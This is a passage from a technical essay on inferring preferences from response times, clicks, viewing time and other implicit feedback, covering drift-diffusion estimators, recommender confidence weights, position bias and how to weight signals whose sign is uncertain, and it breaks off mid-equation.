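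The option a person chooses more often is not always the one they value more on average. Suppose that the early train feels better by 1 on 60% of mornings, and the late train feels better by 3 on the other 40%. The person chooses the early train more often, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, in favour of the late one. A learner cannot tell from choices alone which option the person values more on average unless it assumes something about the noise, for instance that it is symmetric.

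Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that the noise averages out to zero and that people answer faster when the momentary difference is larger. Their condition for inferring a preference for A over B is then:

for every time t, the share of all trials in which the person chose A within t is at least as large as the share in which they chose B within t.

Answers that arrive within t are those where the momentary difference exceeded a certain size. If the condition holds at every t, then differences above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B. The average difference therefore cannot favour B.

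In the train example, the choices of the late train come first because they reflect the larger difference. At a small t, the person has chosen the late train on 40% of mornings and the early train on none, so the condition fails for the early train. It also fails for the late train, because the early train leads by 60% to 40% once all the choices are in. Without further assumptions, the learner should conclude nothing, which is better than trusting the majority.

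In the unbiased drift-diffusion model with a fixed drift rate v, choices of A and choices of B have the same distribution of response times, so the condition depends only on which option the person chose more often. Response times can correct the direction of preference inferred from the majority of choices only when the strength of preference varies between answers.

### Estimating rewards from choices and times

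The learning methods mostly build on one identity. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice is then tanh(bv), and dividing it by the mean response time gives

average choice / mean response time = v / b.

Li and colleagues use this ratio in a linear bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks a question, sees the answer, and has to name the person's favourite option before time runs out. "Linear" means each option's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as price and departure time. The estimator computes the ratio for each question and fits the weights by ordinary linear regression. It doesn't require the value of b, because dividing every option's value by the same b leaves the ranking unchanged.

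If someone answers a question ten times and chooses A every time, the usual estimate from choices alone is the logarithm of 10/0, which is infinite. Dividing the average choice, which is 1 when every choice is A, by the mean response time gives a finite estimate, which is 2 if the mean time was 0.5 and 4 if it was 0.25. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop where people skip most products. It is hard to tell from the skips alone which products they nearly bought, but the slower skips are a clue.

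They also calculated a weight for how much information each question contributes to each of the two estimators. With choices alone and b = 1, the weight is 0.96 at v = 0.2 but only 0.07 at v = 2. With response times included, the weight is the shortest mean response time among the questions asked, which would be 0.48 if all of them had v = 2. The weight with times comes from an upper bound on the variance, so the comparison is conclusive only for strong preferences. In simulations, including times helped little when preferences were weak but did no harm.

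In their main test, Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated that participant's answers to the bandit's questions. In all three datasets, the learner that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than the one that did not. It did almost as well without being given the time people spent reading the question before starting to decide. Because the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, the results show how much response times would help if the model were right, but not whether it is right. Li and colleagues warn that crowdsourced workers may not be consistently attentive.

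The ratio also requires several answers to the same question, whereas datasets for training language models often contain each comparison only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by predicting the mean time from the features of the question. Let Y be the choice (+1 or −1), T the observed time, t the predicted mean time, and r the difference in reward to be learned. Fixing b at 1, the simplest approach would minimise the average of

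(Y − r × t)².

Any error in t then goes straight into r. Their alternative adds a rough first estimate of the reward difference, r₀, which can come from choices alone:

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)².

Suppose the true difference is 2, so that the average choice is 0.96 and the true mean time is 0.48, but the learner predicts a mean time of 0.6. The simple version estimates the difference as 0.96 / 0.6, or about 1.6. With a first estimate of 1.8, the corrected version gives about 1.96, because it adjusts for the gap between the observed and predicted times. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time (0.12) and the first estimate (0.2), so it is very small when both are small. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

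For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of choice-only learning grows exponentially with the size of the reward differences, but only polynomially when the learner also uses response times. They also report better results than choice-only learning on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including an image-preference task. The method protects against errors in the predicted response time, but it still assumes that everyone shares one reward function and that response times follow the drift-diffusion model, so it would not correct for a delay caused by an interruption such as a doorbell.

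A Bayesian learner can use response times without the drift-diffusion model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. In one version of their model, response times follow an exponential distribution whose rate rises with the absolute difference in value and also depends on how fast the person generally responds. They report that models using this behavioural data matched the participants' preferences better. Here too, response time depends on the size of the difference in value but not its sign, so the choices are needed to tell which option the person prefers.

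### Averaging over people who disagree

Training data for language models usually pools the judgements of many anonymous people, who may want different things. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate the average preference of such a group, even if each person answers only once.

If we use only choices, a large group with mild preferences outvotes a small group with strong ones. Suppose b = 1, 70% of people prefer answer A with v = 1, and 30% prefer answer B with v = −3. The average of v is −0.2, which favours B. But 62% of choices will be for A, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices will put the difference at +0.24, favouring A, even if we collect more of them.

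Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its time, and take the average:

estimated average of v = average of (choice × w(t)).

The weight is

w(t) = Σ (c²/t − 1) exp(−c²/2t) / Σ ± c exp(−c²/2t),

where c takes the values b, 3b, 5b and so on, and the signs in the lower sum alternate, starting with plus. They prove that it is the only smooth weight for which the expected value of choice × w(t) equals v for every v. For short times it is close to b/t − 1/b. With b = 1, the weights are:

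| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.0001 |

One answer at time 0.2 has as much weight as about 26 answers at time 1, and an answer at time 3 has almost none. In the example, people with a strong preference for B tend to answer quickly, so their choices get large weights and the estimate converges to −0.2. Using response times corrects the sign of the estimated average preference for the group, although a response time can't show which option any one person prefers.

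This is a confidence weight, a non-negative number that sets how much one observation counts. The weights here come from a model of how people decide rather than being picked by hand, so they are only as good as that model. They are also very sensitive to what the recorded time includes. If someone spends 0.5 reading the options and then decides in 0.2, using the total of 0.7 instead of the decision time lowers the weight from 4.0 to 0.47. Echenique and colleagues can estimate and subtract a reading time that is the same for everyone, but they leave open the harder case in which it varies randomly between people. For long texts that are hard to compare, they suggest treating difficulty as another feature that affects the drift.

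The method also estimates b, using the fastest answers, because very fast answers become rarer as b rises. It assumes that everyone has the same b. If people differ, the basic estimator converges to the b of the least cautious people in the group. Suppose that value is 1, and a more cautious person with b = 2 answers at time 3. Their answer should have a weight of about 0.2 but gets 0.0001, so cautious people's answers would barely count.

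In simulations where the model held, the error of choice-only estimates stopped falling as the data grew, while the new estimator's error kept shrinking. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They measured the cosine similarity between each estimated preference vector and the average of the participants' individual estimates, where 1 means the directions match perfectly. With 5,000 choices, the new estimator reached about 0.998, only slightly better than the choice-only method, which levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

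### Ranking times within groups

A formula that converts response times into preference strength has to account for differences in how fast people read and how cautious they are. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids such a formula by using only the order of the times. It divides the comparisons into groups, or strata, in which times should be comparable, such as all the comparisons by one annotator. Within each group it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest, so an annotator who takes twice as long over everything gets the same ranking. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices larger differences in reward.

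Training uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. For each comparison, the reward model predicts a strength s, the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The method adds a dummy item with strength 0 at the bottom of the ranking. The probability of a ranking is the probability of picking its first item, times the probability of picking its second from those that remain, and so on. At each step, an item's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(s).

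Suppose an annotator made three comparisons, and the model predicts strengths of 1.7 for the fastest, 1.0 for the next and 0.5 for the slowest. The probability of this ranking is

0.505 × 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.16,

compared with 1/24, or 0.04, if all the strengths were zero. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed rankings more probable. The dummy item keeps the choices in play: if the model predicted a negative strength, meaning that the annotator chose the worse option, that comparison would probably rank below the dummy item, contrary to the data. With only one comparison in a group, the probability is exp(s) / (exp(s) + 1), which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons without a recorded time can therefore go into groups of their own.

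Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated data with known rewards. Each full training set had 50 comparisons in five groups, and they multiplied the times in each group by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. They simulated choices and times in three ways: without noise, with noisy choices and separately generated noisy times, and with the drift-diffusion model. ResponseRank matched the choice-only model with 61% to 83% as much data. With the full training sets, the methods predicted this percentage of new choices correctly, averaged over 100 runs:

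| Method | No noise | Separate noise | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseRank | 82.1 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| Choices only | 77.7 | 76.9 | 76.3 |
| ResponseRank with all annotators in one group | 73.3 | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 69.0 | 67.3 | 67.2 |

The gain was smallest with drift-diffusion data, where the times were noisiest. The bottom two rows matter more for anyone considering using real pauses. Shuffling the times so that they carried no information reduced accuracy to about 9 to 10 points below that of the choice-only model. Ranking all the annotators together also did worse than ignoring the times. A model that relies on a meaningless ranking learns less from the choices than it otherwise could.

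Kaufmann and colleagues also measured how well each method recovered preference strength by correlating the true and predicted sizes of the reward differences. With drift-diffusion data, the correlation rose from 0.50 for choices alone to 0.56 for ResponseRank. In the other two conditions, it rose from 0.53 to 0.67 in one and 0.68 in the other.

### Response times from real annotators

The test on real data used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of language model responses, with four annotations per pair. It records which response each annotator preferred, whether the preference was clear or slight, and how long the annotator spent. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, taking the preference for each pair from one randomly chosen annotation.

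They tried three signals of strength. The first was annotation time, ranked against the same annotator's times on texts of similar length. The second was whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight. The third was agreement among the four annotators, with clear preferences counting as 1 and slight ones as 0.5. If three people clearly preferred one response and the fourth slightly preferred the other, the agreement was (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

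The table shows average scores over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models that uses different data from MultiPref.

| Signal of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| None (choices only) | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. Real response times lowered it by 5.4 points and did no better than a random ranking. On new comparisons from MultiPref, response times and random rankings again gave similar accuracy, at 72.4% and 72.2%. Both beat the main choice-only model, which scored 70.9%, but a choice-only model with less training reached 74.2%. Random rankings contain no information about preference strength, so Kaufmann and colleagues attribute their benefit on MultiPref to less overfitting.

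The success of annotator agreement suggests that the ranking method works on real text when the signal is good. The model trained with agreement matched the choice-only score using about 30% fewer pairs, but agreement was expensive to collect because each pair needed four annotators. The small gain from stated strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

Kaufmann and colleagues think the times failed because they covered more than the choice between responses. MultiPref's annotators also rated the strength of their preference, judged the responses separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and gave reasons, so a long time could mean that someone had a strong preference and a lot to say about it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Another possibility is that reading takes up so much of the time that little of the remaining variation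 reflects how close the two responses were. Grouping by text length should have partly corrected for this, but there were only eight length categories, and people may read some texts closely and skim others.

A dataset that recorded when annotators first clicked their preferred response, before any further questions, could help separate these explanations. If response times still ranked comparisons no better than chance, the problem would lie in reading or in the link between time and preference, not in the extra questions. Kaufmann and colleagues also recommend trying datasets with simpler annotation procedures.

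## Clicks, viewing time and confidence weights in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts a person sees next. They learn mostly from implicit feedback such as clicks, purchases and viewing time. Like response time, these signals are easy to record and have many causes. Designers usually assume the sign of each signal (whether it indicates liking or disliking) and use the data only to decide how much weight to give it.

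Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, developed a method for recommending television programmes from viewing records. They point out that these records contain no clear dislikes. Someone who did not watch a programme may dislike it, or may have been out or never have heard of it. Viewing is uncertain evidence too, because the viewer may have fallen asleep. More viewing doesn't always mean more liking, since people may watch their favourite film once and a series they quite like every week. Hu and colleagues therefore use the amount of viewing to set the level of confidence that a person likes a programme, not to measure how much the person likes it.

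### How the method works

Let r be the number of times a person watched a programme, with 0.7 meaning 70% of one showing. The method turns each r into two numbers:

p = 1 if r > 0, and p = 0 if r = 0

c = 1 + α × r

Here p is the assumed preference and c is a confidence weight. The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows with viewing, and Hu and colleagues found that 40 worked well. With α = 40, two viewers and three programmes might look like this:

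| Viewer | Baking | Gardening | Thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | r = 2, p = 1, c = 81 | r = 0, p = 0, c = 1 | r = 0.1, p = 1, c = 5 |
| Ben | r = 1, p = 1, c = 41 | r = 1.5, p = 1, c = 61 | r = 0, p = 0, c = 1 |

The method then describes each viewer by a short list of numbers, x, and each programme by another, y. These numbers are called factors. To predict how well a programme suits a viewer, it multiplies the matching factors and adds up the results, written x·y. It chooses all the factors to minimise

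Σ c × (p − x·y)² + λ × (Σ |x|² + Σ |y|²).

The first sum covers every pair of viewer and programme, including pairs where the viewer never watched the programme. The second part penalises large factors, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. λ sets the size of the penalty.

If the programme factors are fixed, there is an exact formula for the best viewer factors, and the reverse is also true. The method therefore alternates between the two, typically for about ten rounds. With a single factor each, the formula for a viewer is

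x = Σ (c × p × y) / (Σ (c × y²) + λ).

Suppose λ is 1 and the current programme factors are 1 for baking, 0.9 for gardening and 0.2 for the thriller. Ana's factor is then

x = (81 × 1 + 5 × 0.2) / (81 × 1² + 1 × 0.9² + 5 × 0.2² + 1) = 82 / 83.01 = 0.99.

Ana's predictions are 0.99 for baking, 0.89 for gardening and 0.20 for the thriller. The system would recommend gardening, even though its p is 0, because its weight of 1 is small compared with baking's weight of 81. If every weight were 1, Ana's factor would be 0.42 and her prediction for gardening only 0.38.

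The same formula gives Ben a factor of 1.05. The method then updates the programmes, and the new factor for gardening is

y = (61 × 1.05) / (1 × 0.99² + 61 × 1.05² + 1) = 0.93.

Ben's viewing has raised it from 0.90, which slightly raises the prediction for Ana as well.

### Results on television data

Hu and colleagues had four weeks of data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes, which makes about 5 billion pairs of box and programme. Of these, 32 million included some viewing. They gave every unwatched pair the same weight of 1, which let them do most of the calculation for those pairs once and reuse it for every box.

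They tested the method on the following week, leaving out programmes a household had already watched and viewings of less than half a programme. The method ranked all the programmes for each household. Its score was the average position of the programmes the household went on to watch, with 0% being the top of the list. Random rankings would score 50%.

| Method | Average position of watched programmes |
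|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.46% |
| Factors fitted to the raw amounts r (100 factors) | 13.40% |
| Programmes similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Factors fitted to p with equal weights (100 factors) | 10.49% |
| Factors fitted to p with confidence weights (100 factors) | 8.56% |
| Factors fitted to p with confidence weights (200 factors) | 8.35% |

A model fitted to raw viewing amounts, as if they measured liking, did worse than one that found similar programmes. Adding confidence weights improved the score from 10.49% to 8.56% (lower is better).

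The weights in this test came from a different formula, because r ranged from nearly 0 for channel-flipping to several hundred for households that recorded the same programme for hours every day. Hu and colleagues used

c = 1 + α × log(1 + r / 0.00000001).

If α is again 40, the weight is 646 for a tenth of a programme, 738 for one programme and 922 for a hundred. Watching a thousand times as much raises the weight by less than half, while any viewing counts hundreds of times more than none. The improvement therefore probably came mostly from weighting watched programmes above unwatched ones, and much less from distinguishing long viewing from short.

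### The sign is an assumption

In both formulas, any viewing counts as liking and no viewing counts as not liking. The amount of viewing affects only the weight, which is never below 1. If Ana watched the baking programme twice because the presenter infuriated her, r would still be 2 and the system would still recommend gardening. When the system wrongly infers that a viewer liked a programme, a larger weight only makes that mistake count for more.

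The test could not have revealed such mistakes, because it also counted viewing as success. If a household kept watching programmes it regretted, a system that predicted this would score well. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that predicting future viewing is not the purpose of a recommender, and that anything better is difficult to test without surveying people.

They also found that predictions were about as good for households that watched a moderate amount of television as for those that watched a lot. They suggest this may be because several people share the television in the heaviest-viewing homes. More viewing data from a shared television does not show who was watching.

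### Correcting for position, exposure and viewing time

People click more on items near the top of a list. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes as they searched with Google. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first much more. In a second experiment, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results for some participants. These participants clicked results at an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 for those who saw the normal order. If they had clicked the same results regardless of position, the average would have been about 8.3 on a page of ten. Position therefore had a large effect, although people still went further down the page to find better results. The experiment had only 22 participants across three conditions.

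A common model of this bias, which *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) also uses, is

P(click) = P(the item is relevant to the person) × P(the person examines that position).

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for position bias by giving each click a weight of 1 divided by the probability that the user examined the result. Suppose two results are each relevant to half of all searchers, but 90% of people look at the first position and only 30% at the fifth. In 1,000 searches, the results get 450 and 150 clicks. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.3 gives 500 for each, which is the number of searchers to whom it is relevant. The method gives the right answer on average if its click model holds and the examination probabilities are accurate. The weights are always positive, so every click still counts in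 favour of the item.

A platform can estimate the probabilities by swapping items at random and measuring how their clicks change. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* notes that companies ration such experiments and schedule them months ahead. Without random swaps, the effect of position is hard to separate from the effect of item quality.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a "spot-work" platform, where people find one-off shifts, the chance that a user marks a listing as a favourite falls by about 10 percentage points between positions 1 and 16. The platform had not randomised the order, so some of that fall may reflect better listings at the top. Position bias can also lead developers to choose a worse ranking method if they tune a system on raw clicks, according to *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback*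 (2026).

A related problem is that people cannot choose what they have not seen. In the eye-tracking study, people who clicked the top result had looked at the second result before clicking in 57% of cases, and at the fifth in only 9%. The lack of a click on the fifth result is therefore almost no evidence that it was irrelevant. The weighting method of 2016 avoids this problem by learning only from clicks. Hu and colleagues suggested, but did not test, giving unwatched programmes different weights depending on whether the viewer could easily have watched them, for instance whether a favourite programme was on at the same time.

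Viewing time needs its own corrections. Hu and colleagues ignored short viewings in their test. They also reduced r when programmes followed one another without a change of channel, because the television might have been left on. They halved r for the third programme in a row and cut it by about 98% for the fifth. They did not report how much either step helped.

A viewing-time threshold in seconds is misleading for online video because 20 seconds may be all of one clip but a tenth of another. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) describes several remedies. Some compare viewing times only among videos of similar length, or against what is usual for that viewer and that video. Another treats the end of a video as a cut-off, since someone who would have watched for a minute can spend only 15 seconds on a 15-second clip.

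Viewing time may not separate wanted from unwanted videos, even when it is measured as a share of a video's length. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) compared videos that users had reported as unwanted with the rest. In both groups, the most common viewing times were close to zero. Of all interactions, 21% involved no viewing. Treating every skip as a dislike would count against many videos that nobody had reported, although not reporting a video does not mean that a user liked it.

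### When engagement and stated preferences differ

All these corrections still assume that engagement counts in favour of an item. But someone may watch a video for a long time because its instructions are confusing, or leave a page after five seconds because it gave them the train time they wanted. Among earlier studies reviewed by Joachims and colleagues, one found that reading time indicated interest in news stories, while another found that it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate whether search results were relevant.

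There is better evidence about outrage and argument. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of the social network X. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values users said they held. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the posts that X's algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15. It also depended on how people engaged:

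| Type of engagement | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People tend to like and repost posts that match their values, as a recommender would assume, but replies show no clear relationship in either direction. Yet the code that X published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts they disagree with, which leads the algorithm to show them more such posts. They have not tested this explanation causally, and their evidence on replies is thin because replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. The study also measured whether posts matched people's values, not whether people wanted to see them.

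In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users directly whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's choices also expressed considerably more anger.

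In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined how the two kinds of preference differ within the same person. They gave 20 young Americans a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them significantly more. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy theory post and then getting many similar ones. The researchers excluded people whose engagement matched their stated preferences, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

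Figures from Facebook's short-video feed suggest that engagement usually has the right sign but can be very weak evidence. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a survey asking viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos Meta's earlier rules had identified as interesting to them were a match. Meta's other accuracy figures imply that about 39% of all the surveyed videos matched, so the rules did only a little better than chance. A positive result from the rules had a log-likelihood ratio of about +0.37.

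Meta then trained a model on the survey answers, which raised the 48.3% to 63.2% and the log-likelihood ratio to about +0.97. The model's inputs included existing predictions of engagement, which may have contained information about interest that the earlier rules missed. These are Meta's own figures, and Meta does not explain what the earlier rules were.

Other evidence is more favourable to engagement. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that viewers' reported satisfaction correlates strongly with their behaviour, but that behaviour alone does not establish how satisfied they were. Some engagement is also deliberate, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) distinguishes implicit feedback that people give intentionally from implicit feedback they give unintentionally.

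### Why more data helps with clicks but not with pauses

Clicks and pauses can both have causes unrelated to preference. But a click selects one item from those on the screen, and there is usually good reason to count it in that item's favour, whereas a pause can't be assumed to favour the item by default.

The main distortions are also easier to measure for clicks than for pauses. A platform controls the order of its results, so it can shuffle them to find out how much position affects clicks. An assistant could also shuffle the travel plans it suggests, but this would not show whether people paused out of reluctance or because they were reading carefully.

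Suppose a platform shows two videos 10,000 times each, in random positions, and gets 600 clicks on the first and 450 on the second. The difference is almost five times its standard error, so accidental clicks are unlikely to explain it. If clicks count in a video's favour, the first video appeals to more people.

Suppose an assistant proposes each of two travel plans 10,000 times, and people pause over the first plan 40% of the time and the second 20% of the time. This difference is more than thirty times its standard error, but it fits either explanation of the pauses, and another 10,000 proposals would not show which is right.

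## What confidence weights can and cannot do when the sign is unknown

If nobody knows whether a pause counts for or against a travel plan, giving pauses a small weight limits how far each one moves the learner. But a confidence weight cannot be negative, so it can shrink a signal but not reverse it. Hu and colleagues gave weights of this kind to television viewing, and took the sign from the assumption that people like what they watch. Echenique and colleagues gave them to response times, and took the sign from the person's choice.

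### The correct weight for a known reliability

Suppose an assistant reads each signal as "for" or "against" a plan, and the reading agrees with the person's preference with probability q, whether or not they like the plan. A "for" reading then has probability q if they like it and 1 − q if they don't, so its log-likelihood ratio is

weight = log(q / (1 − q)).

An "against" reading has the same ratio with a minus sign, so the assistant adds the weight for every "for" reading and subtracts it for every "against" reading.

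| Reliability q | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

The same formula can be used to combine experts' votes on a yes-or-no question. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that it minimises the probability of error if the experts' reliabilities are known, they err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If one answer is more likely, the learner only has to add the prior log-odds. Independence is a more serious restriction, particularly for pauses. A slow reader pauses over everything for the same reason, so a hundred of their pauses provide much less evidence than a hundred independent signals.

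An expert who is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time because, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes, we can negate the predictions of someone who is consistently wrong. Suppose three signals with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 all read "for". The correct log-odds total is 0.41 + 0.41 − 2.20 = −1.39, or odds of 4 to 1 against the plan. If the weights can't be negative, the learner can at best ignore the third signal, which leaves odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour.

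Berend and Kontorovich also consider reliabilities that the learner must estimate from cases with known answers. If a signal agreed with the answer in 3 cases out of 10, its estimated reliability is 0.3 and the formula gives a weight of −0.85. With very few cases the weight can be extreme, and a signal that was wrong three times out of three would get minus infinity. For small samples they analyse a less extreme weight, the estimated reliability minus one half, which would be −0.5 for that signal. Both weights can be negative, and the learner needs known answers to calculate either one.

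### A small weight postpones the wrong conclusion

An assistant that assumes q = 0.6 when the truth is 0.4 will get about 20 more wrong readings than right ones in every 100. Each of those 20 adds 0.405 to the log-odds of the wrong answer, for a total of 8.1, or odds of about 3,300 to 1 in its favour.

If the weight is cut to a tenth, 0.0405, the odds after 100 signals are only 2.25 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. After 1,000 signals, however, the expected surplus is 200, and 200 × 0.0405 is 8.1 again, so the assistant reaches the same error with ten times as much data.

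If every signal has the same weight, the size of that weight doesn't affect which side ends up ahead. Having more signals makes it much less likely that the system will avoid the error by luck. The chance that most signals point the right way is about 2% with 100 signals and far below one in a billion with 1,000.

A small weight is still useful if better evidence keeps arriving. Suppose the person also gives explicit answers with a reliability of 0.9. Each answer moves the log-odds towards the truth by 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 on average, while each misread pause moves them away by 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081. The answers outweigh the pauses as long as there are fewer than about 22 pauses for each answer. Giving pauses a tenth of the weight raises that limit to about 217. A designer who has plenty of explicit answers can therefore keep doubtful signals from outweighing them by giving those signals little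 weight. This works least well when the person rarely answers, which is also when a designer would most like to use implicit feedback.

### When the sign depends on the situation

Suppose the assistant records whether the person opens a plan for a second look. Before booking, a second look usually means they are interested, but after booking it usually means something is wrong. If the assistant always reads a second look as "for" and its absence as "against", the reliability of that reading might be 0.9 before booking and 0.1 afterwards.

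If the two situations are equally common and the assistant doesn't distinguish them, the overall reliability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The correct weight is then zero, because the signal provides no information. An assistant that knows whether the person has booked can use a weight of +2.20 in one situation and −2.20 in the other.

We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Someone who starts at even odds has one bit of uncertainty about whether the person likes the plan. After a signal with q = 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is

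−0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.47 bits,

so the signal carries 0.53 bits. It carries just as much at q = 0.1. An assistant that knows the situation but can only use non-negative weights would have to ignore every second look after booking. It would get 0.53 bits half the time and nothing otherwise, or 0.27 on average.

Pooling is more dangerous when one situation is more common. If 70% of the signals come before booking, the pooled reliability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, which looks like the weight of an ordinary noisy signal. But for a plan observed only after booking, 90% of the readings will be wrong, and the assistant will become more confident in the wrong answer as readings accumulate.

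### When the sign is fixed but unknown

In the third example, q is the same for every signal from a given person, but the assistant doesn't know whether it is 0.6 or 0.4 and considers both equally likely. It reads a pause as "against" and a quick answer as "for".

Suppose it proposes plan A 100 times and sees 60 pauses, then proposes plan B 100 times and sees 40. Two explanations fit these numbers equally well:

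- The person dislikes A and likes B, and q is 0.6.
- The person likes A and dislikes B, and q is 0.4.

The probability of a pause is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B under both explanations, so the likelihoods are identical. Explanations in which the person feels the same about both plans fit much worse. If the assistant starts with even odds on each plan, the odds that the person likes exactly one of them are now about 1,660 to 1, but the probability that the person likes A is still exactly one half. More proposals would increase those odds without changing the probability that the person likes A.

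If an assistant first averaged the two possible reliabilities, it would get q = 0.5 and a weight of zero, so it would miss even the grouping. To avoid this, it has to keep both values of q as separate hypotheses, each with its own set of preferences.

With 50 plans instead of two, the assistant could eventually use the signals to sort the plans into two groups, and knowing whether the person likes one plan could show which group they like. If the person cancelled A and explained that they disliked it, q is almost certainly 0.6 and they almost certainly like B. This observation is an anchor, meaning that its relation to the preference is known independently of the other signals and can be used to interpret them. The other conclusions are only as reliable as the anchor, so if there is a 10% chance that the assistant misunderstood the cancellation, there is also about a 10% chance that it has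 swapped likes and dislikes for every other plan.

Prior knowledge can also partly settle the sign. If the assistant starts out 70% sure that pauses count against a plan, it will end up 70% sure that the person dislikes A, however many pauses it sees. Knowing how often the person likes plans can help more. Suppose they like 70% of all plans, independently of one another, and ten plans fall into groups of eight and two. The odds that they like the larger group rather than the smaller one are then (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 160 to 1. This information comes from the assumed 70% rate, so if that rate is wrong, the inferred sign may be wrong too.

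### Correcting labels and rewards for known errors

Some machine-learning methods, such as loss correction, can reverse a misleading signal if the designer knows how often it misleads. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) developed loss correction for training data with wrong labels. Suppose a designer labels plans "liked" or "disliked" according to how a person reacted to them. Let e₊ be the probability that a plan the person likes gets the label "disliked", and e₋ the probability that a plan they dislike gets the label "liked".

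A learning algorithm normally adjusts its predictions to reduce a loss, a number that says how bad a prediction is given the label. Call the loss L₊ if the true label is "liked" and L₋ if it is "disliked". The aim is to find replacement losses, C₊ for an observed "liked" and C₋ for an observed "disliked", that equal the true loss on average:

(1 − e₊) × C₊ + e₊ × C₋ = L₊

e₋ × C₊ + (1 − e₋) × C₋ = L₋

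Solving the two equations gives

C₊ = ((1 − e₋) × L₊ − e₊ × L₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

C₋ = ((1 − e₊) × L₋ − e₋ × L₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

For instance, suppose e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.1, and a prediction has a loss of 0.2 if the person likes the plan and 1.5 if they don't. The corrected losses are −0.45 and 1.72. If the person likes the plan, the corrected loss averages 0.7 × (−0.45) + 0.3 × 1.72 = 0.2, which equals the original loss.

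The formula breaks down when e₊ and e₋ add up to one, because the denominator is then zero. With e₊ = 0.7 and e₋ = 0.3, the two equations would be

0.3 × C₊ + 0.7 × C₋ = 0.2

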